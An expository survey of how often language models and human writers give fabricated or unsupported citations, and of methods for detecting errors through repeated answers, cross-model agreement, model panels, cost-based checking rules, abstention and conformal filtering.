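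*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* shows that the share of references GPT-4o invented varied widely by topic. The model wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders, with 176 references in total. When researchers tried to find them, they concluded that it had invented 6% of those on major depression, 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. Someone who checked only the references on depression would have underestimated the fabrication rate for the other two disorders almost fivefold. However, the researchers could check all of these references, so the result is only indirect evidence about claims that nobody can check.

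An ordinary test can't provide the value of *u*, because every test question needs an answer key, which excludes questions that nobody can answer. Adding questions makes the estimate of *a* more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about *u*.

Testers can still check more claims than a single user can. They can pay for access to archives, hire specialists and spend hours on one claim, so a test can cover many claims that users cannot verify themselves. They can also ask about things that nobody knows yet and wait for the answer, as Goldman's layperson waits for the eclipse. SciPredict comes close to this by asking about recent experiments. But questions that are eventually answered may differ from those that never are, and no test can check a date of birth that nobody recorded.

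The inference has the same gap when the adviser is a person. A client who has found her lawyer right about every filing deadline has no direct evidence about the quality of the lawyer's advice on a risk that never materialised. She still has some reason to trust that advice, since the lawyer probably took similar care with both. But Kahneman and Klein hold that experts need good feedback, which is a reason to expect people, too, to be less reliable where nobody finds out about their mistakes.

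### How often people misquote their sources

A citation can make a claim much easier to check, since the reader has to open only one page instead of searching for evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about any cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A citation counts as supported if the answer to the first two is yes, but the source may still be inadequate, for instance if it is a small study of adults and the reader wants to know the dose for a child.

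People often cite sources that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared a total of 32,074 quotations in medical writing with their sources. A quotation here is any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The pooled error rate was 16.9%. Serious errors, in which the source did not back the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors 7.8%. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which the writer cites a review article instead of the original research.

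Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives examples of both kinds of error. One paper stated that the lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure, but it cited a study of rats in which kidney failure had persisted even after lead levels returned to normal. In a case counted as minor, a paper reported no link between vitamin A levels in the blood and cancer, but its source covered only breast cancer. That error might still matter to a reader concerned about another cancer, such as lung cancer.

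Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement over time in quotations dating from 1984 to 2022.

Baethge and Jergas's previous estimate was much higher, mainly because of its denominator. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the error rate at 25.4%. Most of the studies behind that figure had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper typically quotes each reference about one and a half times. When they recalculated the rate per quotation for the same 28 studies, it fell to 17.0%.

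A model whose citations failed one time in ten would therefore compare well with published medical authors. Human writers also have more time than a chatbot, and they have reviewers and editors who could catch their mistakes.

### Invented, garbled and unsupported references

When medical authors make citation errors, the source usually exists, though Mogull quotes a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* who called some cited sources "occasionally even imaginary". Language models invent references much more often. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or other details. A reference can also be correct in every detail and still not support the claim it is cited for.

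| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A decision that no court ever issued | Search a database for it |
| Garbled reference | A real article with the wrong authors | Compare the details with the database |
| Unsupported claim | A study of rats cited for a claim about people | Read the source |

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two raters checked 300 references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on the intensive care of neurological patients. They found that 85 (28%) did not exist and another 80 (27%) were real but inaccurate. Specialised tools may do better. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool tested gave invented references except OpenEvidence, which is built for medicine and may search existing collections of articles. But Claude, a general tool,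 found 21 real and relevant articles that neither the medical database PubMed nor any other tool in the comparison found.

A working link does not prove that a reference is real. GPT-4o attached DOIs (permanent identifiers for articles) to 33 of the references it invented on mental disorders, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

Software can remove most dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that between 5% and 18% of the web addresses that models cited did not open. Some had been real pages that later disappeared. The researchers counted the rest as invented because the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had no record of them. They then gave three models a program that tests each address, and let the models correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%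 for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged as invented. The program tests only whether a page opens, so it can't detect when a working page doesn't support the claim.

### Whether medical and legal sources support the answers

SourceCheckup is an automated method for testing whether a chatbot's medical sources support what it says. The researchers describe it fully in an early version of their study, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*

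1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a page from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference work UpToDate or a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements, and a program downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

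Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. That was more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited sources supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

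These two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some of the answers. In a sample from the early version, 72 answers contained 330 statements, or between four and five each on average. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about a fifth of answers of that length would be fully supported, but just over half were.

The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 16.9% for medical authors. SourceCheckup counts every medical statement in an answer, including those for which the model gave no source, while none of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled checked for claims that were missing a needed reference. But SourceCheckup is also lenient, because it accepts support from any source in the answer, even if the model attached a different one to the statement. An unsupported statement can still be true. For example, a chatbot might correctly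 describe a drug's side effects but link to a page about its price, so the reader can't confirm the description from the link.

Legal research tools had similar problems. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in the published version of their Stanford study. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates do not isolate citation errors. All the tools searched legal documents before answering. The models behind the medical and legal results are now old.

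### Research agents in 2026

More recently, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 research questions. For each cited claim, it checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether the page supported the specific facts in the claim. The last column of the table, calculated from these results, gives the smallest possible share of claims whose cited page was relevant but did not support them.

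| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim | Relevant but unsupported, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will nearly always find something that looks right. She has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the report to discover that a claim is unsupported. Citations from these agents therefore save her much less work than they seem to.

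Citations may also reassure readers more than they should. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, family doctors said that looking at the references gave them a sense of security, and described judging whether the source was reliable. But a reliable source may not address the claim it is cited for. Expert knowledge doesn't fully solve this problem. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. They readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers, but a list of error types seemed to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked.

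The failure rates that Onweller and colleagues report are probably too high. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to support. A language model judged the citations and had to mark uncertain cases as failures, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The best model's failure rate of 23% is about three times the 8.0% rate of serious errors by medical authors, but differences in method could account for some of that gap. Developers have since released newer models.

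When models searched more, the pages they cited were less likely to support their claims. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With a limit of 2 uses, pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. Links worked and pages were relevant more than 90% of the time at every limit. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

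*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors arise in three open-source systems in which several models pass material to one another. One model may search and summarise, another write notes, and a third assemble the report. In MS-Agent, the model that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62%. The two systems use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

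In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning that nothing it had received fully supported the sentence. The others were citation mistakes, in which the material supported the sentence but the orchestrator left out a citation, attached too few or relied on notes that had none. Many unsupported sentences in these reports therefore had a basis that the reader couldn't see. The figures come from only 20 research questions, and the automated judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

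Hirsch and colleagues fixed part of the problem by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and by giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. These changes raised by 5 percentage points the share of claims that their citations supported. The second change resembles the old rule that human authors should cite the original study and not somebody's summary of it.

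### Invented references in published papers

Laboratory tests show what models produce, but authors can remove invented references before they publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many remain. They searched large academic databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Formatting problems or gaps in the databases had always left a small share unmatched. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers attribute the increase to language models.

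By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles, were invented. The figure was 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 147,000 invented references for the whole of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

This method can't show which references are invented, and it assumes that the rate of ordinary mismatches hasn't changed. The rate of invented references was higher in papers whose wording suggested the use of AI, which makes the estimate more believable. Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, so a reader who looked up two or three would probably find nothing wrong. About 79% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, and 85% of the invented references in a sample of biology preprints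 remained in the published journal versions.

In published medical papers, misquotation is still far more common than nonexistent references. Serious errors appear in 8.0% of quotations, about 30 times the 0.27% of references that don't exist. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of quotations and the other a share of references, but that can't explain such a large difference. A journal that checked only whether references exist would miss most of the faulty ones.

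### Invented cases in court filings

The most widely reported count of invented citations comes from the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The count was 712 in December 2025, with about 90% of those cases from that year, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most cases involve people representing themselves.

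Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count shows that the problem has reached courts in dozens of countries and continued long after *Mata v. Avianca* made it famous. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. The 2,334 decisions would equal about 0.2% of the total if there were a million such filings, and almost 5% if there were 50,000.

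The count also leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed or that the judge didn't mention. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, so the figures can't be used to rank countries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British list that reached 100 cases in October 2026, but that total includes suspected cases.

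Quarterly case counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the trend, but some of the fall could come from delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 in late December 2025. If the quarterly counts go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

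A fall in invented cases would also be weak evidence that lawyers misdescribe fewer real ones. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten instances of invented case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one of false quotation. A lawyer who looks up every case name before filing will catch the invented cases, but she, her opponent or the judge has to read a real decision to find out whether it supports her argument.

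## What agreement between answers or models shows

A user who can't check a claim can ask the chatbot again or ask a different one. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and she knows to look further. If they match, they may both be right or both contain the same mistake, so how much she learns from a match depends on how often mistakes repeat across answers.

### How semantic entropy works

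Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed an automatic test for hallucinations that asks a model the same question repeatedly. The test measures semantic entropy, which is how widely the model's answers differ in meaning.

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another model compares them, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer.
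3. Calculate the spread across the groups, where p is the share of answers in a group:

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigns to it, but counting the answers works about as well. The table shows the counting version applied to a question about the capital of Australia.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
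| Canberra ten times, in different words | 0 |
| Sydney ten times, in different words | 0 |
| Canberra seven times, three other cities once each | 0.94 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

Canberra and Sydney get the same score in the first two rows because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right. Semantic entropy can detect variable error, which changes when the question is repeated, but not systematic error, which recurs. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and said that their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception.

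The study tested six models, all now obsolete, on five sets of questions, including trivia and life sciences. The method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that ignored meaning. Some of the failures came from how the method grouped answers. When asked when a television service began, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the method treated these as conflicting.

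### Errors that repetition misses

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separately examines errors that a model repeats every time. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that with fifteen answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that didn't. It can fall below chance because semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same error every time, but often slightly above zero when the model is right.

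Models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they were based on. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took false answers to which small models had given a probability of at least 95%, and asked each question ten more times. In 68% of cases, the model kept giving the same false name.

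Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51 over the later stages of training. They give these figures while discussing high-confidence errors, so the drop may be smaller across all answers. Moon found that preference training hardly changed how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two results seem to conflict but could both be right, because Moon measured the probabilities of multiple-choice options, while Huang and colleagues measured the spread of repeated answers.

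*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of agreement as a warning sign. It uses results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who collected 50 answers to each question. Some of the questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases, only slightly below the 52% for all cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the error rate was 36% in high-agreement cases and 48% overall. Ding notes that a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

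Better models may gain less from taking the majority of several answers because fewer of their remaining errors vary from one answer to the next. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), researchers tested models on a law school admission test, which measures reasoning rather than recall. Small models scored about four to five points higher when the researchers took the majority of five answers. Leading models gained almost nothing because, when they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

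Althoubi's experiment isolates reasoning as one possible cause of matching wrong answers. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi compared two of them in both modes. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. But reasoning also cut the share of questions the models usually got wrong from 37% to 14%. Users are better off with reasoning on, though a repeated answer is then weaker evidence of correctness on the questions that remain difficult.

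An invented example shows how much repeating questions can help. A model is asked 100 questions. It always gets 80 right and always gives the same wrong answer to another 10. On the last 10, it is right half the time and otherwise gives a different wrong answer each time. A user who asks each question once gets about 15 wrong answers. If she asks three times in separate chats and accepts only answers that match all three times, she accepts about 91, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among the answers she accepts falls from 15% to 11%, and asking thirty times would not reduce it further.

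### When two models accept the same false claim

A second model might not repeat the first one's fixed errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

chance that both accept = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept as true. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much the two models tend to be wrong about the same claims, and is 0 if their errors are independent.

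Suppose that Model F accepts 10% of false claims and Model G accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 0.5 × √(0.10 × 0.90) × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.3 percentage points, so both would accept about 3.8%. This share can't exceed 5%, because G accepts no more than that.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | F's errors that G also accepts | G's errors that F also accepts |
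|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 38% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% | 100% |

Checking F's answers with G will catch at least half of F's errors, no matter how strongly their errors are correlated, but checking the answers of G, the better model, with F may catch none of G's errors. A second model is therefore most useful when it is at least as accurate as the first.

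Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims from five datasets. On average, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 30% of cases. Many models tended to answer "yes" regardless of the claim, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 13%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so a current chatbot should do better.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. The comparison used the models' internal activity rather than their text. By one method, the share fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. By another method, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the overlap depended only on how accurate the models were. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters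 a great deal, but who made them is a poor guide to choosing.

The study also checks for shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. After the correction for answering "yes", this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

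### How often models give the same wrong answer

The formula applies to yes-or-no answers. When a user asks two chatbots an open question, a false answer gains support only if both give it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions.

| Collection of results | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
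|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions both missed, even though they have no publicly known connection.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This held even after they controlled for the company that made each model and, where they had the data, for its design and size. They suggest this may be because models are becoming more alike, and cite research that found similar internal representations in different models, but they don't test this explanation.

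Some explanations for the pattern are less worrying. Weak models that guess spread their errors across all the options, while stronger models rule out the implausible ones and choose the same tempting wrong answer. Faulty answer keys also contribute, since good models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong. Bradley looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards these cases as exceptional, so they can't explain most of the overlap.

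These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model would catch the first one's error. *Too Consistent to Detect* comes closer to measuring this. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Llama is a much larger model, which probably helped.

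Other evidence also favours asking a different model over asking the same one again. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable each token was under the second model. This flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The method requires access to token probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have.

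A second model can't confirm much on a subject where its own answers are unreliable. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a test with 160 business and finance questions, in which models graded answers without seeing the correct ones. The models agreed with human experts mainly on questions that they could have answered correctly themselves. Two chatbots that search the web may also agree because both found the same mistaken page.

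### Panels of models

If two models are better than one, nine might seem better still. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. To express how much independent information such a panel contains, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

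effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, this formula gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the number of independent votes above 2.6.

The majority answer from the panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a user would need an answer key to know which model was best. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the others, because the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model dissented.

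Panels sometimes do better than their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts did better than any single combination, even though their votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Changing the prompt added less independence than changing the model family.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) sets an upper limit on the accuracy of any vote among models. If every model gets a question wrong, no way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this limit, because panels with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their models are wrong on the same question.

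Question format made a large difference. Of 79 multiple-choice science questions, none was missed by every model. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, 10 were missed by every model. People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably make panels of models look safer than they are.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. When Chen combined models three at a time on a hard test, the majority answer was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three models, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Voting worked better with models of similar quality. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model, and a vote among three of them was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the single best model.

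### Second opinions from people

Professionals' errors are correlated too, even when they work separately, because some cases are hard for everyone. This effect can be strong when conditions differ greatly in difficulty. Newman-Toker estimates that 62% of spinal abscess diagnoses are missed or delayed, compared with 1.5% for heart attacks. In a hypothetical group of patients, half with each condition, two doctors who missed diagnoses at those rates, with independent errors within each condition, would both miss about 19% of the patients. If their errors were independent across the whole group, they would both miss only about 10%. The difference corresponds to an error correlation of 0.42. A patient with a spinal abscess would gain much less from a second opinion than the doctors' average accuracy suggests.

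The biopsy study gives a rough idea of how independent a colleague's diagnosis is. Pathologists agreed with a colleague's diagnosis only somewhat less often than with their own earlier one, by 10 percentage points for atypia and 3 for invasive cancer. But agreement alone doesn't show dependence, since two pathologists can agree because both are right.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators, who weren't professionals, provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours the annotators because the answer key is the majority answer of the same people. If most of them share a misconception, it counts as the right answer, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. The method also simulates each annotator by drawing from everyone's pooled answers, so it can't detect whether two particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

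A person and a model may be more independent of each other than two models are, but the evidence is indirect. The results on Dutch word puzzles, newspaper corrections and legal research suggest that people and models often make different mistakes, but none measures how often a person and a model accept the same false claim. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would be more independent.

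The value of a person's agreement with a model depends on the person reaching the answer separately. A doctor may agree with a model because both learned an outdated guideline from the same text, and a doctor who looks the question up in a chatbot adds little to the chatbot's answer. Reviewing a model's answer is also a different task from answering the question afresh. A pharmacist can give a more independent opinion on a dose if asked what it should be before hearing the chatbot's figure.

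## Deciding which answers to accept, check or refuse

Someone with a doubtful answer can act on it, check it first or do without it. The choice between acting and checking depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong
- L, the loss if she acts on a wrong answer
- d, the share of errors that the check catches
- k, the cost of the check

Acting on the answer unchecked costs p × L on average. Checking costs k and still lets some errors through, so its average cost is k + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper whenever

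p × d × L > k

This assumes that an error causes no further loss once the check catches it, and that the check never rejects a right answer. If the check does reject some right answers, k should include the resources spent following up these false alarms.

### A drug dose and a quiz answer

In an invented example, a carer asks a chatbot for the dose of a drug. Most wrong doses do little harm, but a few do a great deal, so the average loss from a wrong dose is $20,000. Calling a pharmacist takes $5 worth of the carer's time and catches 95% of wrong doses. A man practising for a pub quiz asks the same chatbot for the longest river in France. A wrong answer would lose him one point, which he values at 50 cents, and looking up the river takes effort he values at $1.

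| | Drug dose | Quiz answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 1% | 20% |
| Loss from acting on an error (L) | $20,000 | $0.50 |
| Errors the check catches (d) | 95% | 95% |
| Cost of the check (k) | $5 | $1 |
| Average cost without a check | $200 | $0.10 |
| Average cost with a check | $15 | about $1 |
| Checking pays if p is above | 0.026% | never |

The carer should call the pharmacist even if the chatbot gets 999 doses in 1,000 right, because the call is worth making at any error rate above about 1 in 3,800. The quiz player shouldn't check an answer even if he knows it has a 50% chance of being wrong.

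Doing without the answer can also do harm. If the carer will see the doctor tomorrow and the drug can wait, refusing to act on the answer might only cause her some worry, valued at $2, which is less than the $15 for a checked answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the option of refusing to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm from an error against the harm from declining to decide. Without a check, the rule is to refuse when p × L exceeds the harm from having no answer.

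### When the chance of error is unknown or always the same

Neither the carer nor the quiz player needs a good estimate of p, because any plausible value leads to the same decision. The estimate matters when different plausible values lead to different decisions. Suppose a journalist wants to publish a date that a chatbot gave her. An error in print would cost her $100, and a $4 search of the archive would catch 80% of errors, so checking pays only if p is above 5%. If she knows only that p is between 1% and 20%, she can't tell whether to check, and her best option is to estimate p by checking a random sample of answers.

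Under the rule, she should check either all her answers or none if p is the same for all of them. At 4%, each check costs $4 and saves $3.20 on average, so she should check nothing and accept four errors in every 100 dates. At 6%, each check saves $4.80 on average, so she should check everything.

She does better if some dates are riskier than others and she can tell which. Suppose the average risk of error is still 4%, but 20 of every 100 dates have a 16% chance of being wrong and the other 80 have a 1% chance. Checking the 20 risky dates costs $80 and saves $256, so being able to recognise them gains her $176 per 100 dates. Adviser B's client can't make this gain because Adviser B's errors are evenly spread.

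But even that client can sort her answers by L, the harm a wrong answer would do, because Schneier and Sanders's worry about random errors concerns only p, the chance that an answer is wrong. A wrong date for an alleged crime matters more than a wrong date for a village fair, so under the rule, she would check the crime date first even if both were equally likely to be wrong.

### Coverage and error

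A chatbot's developer can apply the same reasoning to all users at once by having the system withhold its least confident answers. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. The table shows an invented system that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its answers are sorted into groups of 20, from most to least confident.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Wrong in this group of 20 | Coverage | Error rate among answers given | Right answers withheld |
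|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 20% | 0% | 60 |
| 95% | 1 | 40% | 2.5% | 41 |
| 85% | 2 | 60% | 5% | 23 |
| 70% | 5 | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 | 100% | 20% | 0 |

Withholding the last group removes 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Withholding the next removes only 5 wrong answers and 15 right ones, so each further gain in accuracy means losing more right answers for every wrong one removed. *I-CALM* makes the related point that lower coverage isn't harmful in itself. The harm comes from withholding answers indiscriminately, as a system would if its confidence were unrelated to its errors. Every row would then show an error rate of about 20%.

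The error rate in the fourth column can mislead a developer who is choosing where to stop. At 80% coverage it is 10%, but 25% of the answers given at 70% confidence are wrong. The cost rule requires the 25% rate, because those are the answers the decision affects.

The percentages in the first column are only labels for settings, so the tester has to measure the error rate at each setting. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats confidence thresholds the same way.

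A better confidence signal can let a model answer many more questions at the same error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two signals for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on science questions. One is the average probability of the words in the model's answer, and the other comes from asking the model to verify the answer. To keep its error rate at 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of questions using the first signal but 46.3% using the second. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When the model answered 80% of those questions, the second signal reduced the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%.

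Researchers can also use coverage to compare systems that decline different numbers of questions, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts one system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

### How conformal filtering works

Withholding a whole answer discards the true claims in it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed removing only the doubtful claims. They set the threshold for removal using conformal prediction, a statistical method for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit.

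1. Collect a model's answers to n test questions, split each answer into single claims and mark every claim true or false.
2. Score each claim. In one version, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the question, and the score was the number of those answers that contained the claim.
3. For each question, note the highest score that any false claim received. Removing every claim up to that score would leave only true ones.
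4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of failures the user will tolerate.
5. In the answer to a new question, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims for nine test questions have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. A new question also has a highest-scoring false claim, but nobody has identified it. If the new question comes from the same pool as the other nine, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim.

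Nine test questions are too few for a target of 95%, because the rule would use the tenth score and there are only nine. A 95% target needs at least 19 questions, and 99% needs at least 99.

The method guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − α of filtered answers will contain no false claims, where an empty answer counts as a success. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could swap places with any test question without changing the odds. It also depends on correct marking in the first step.

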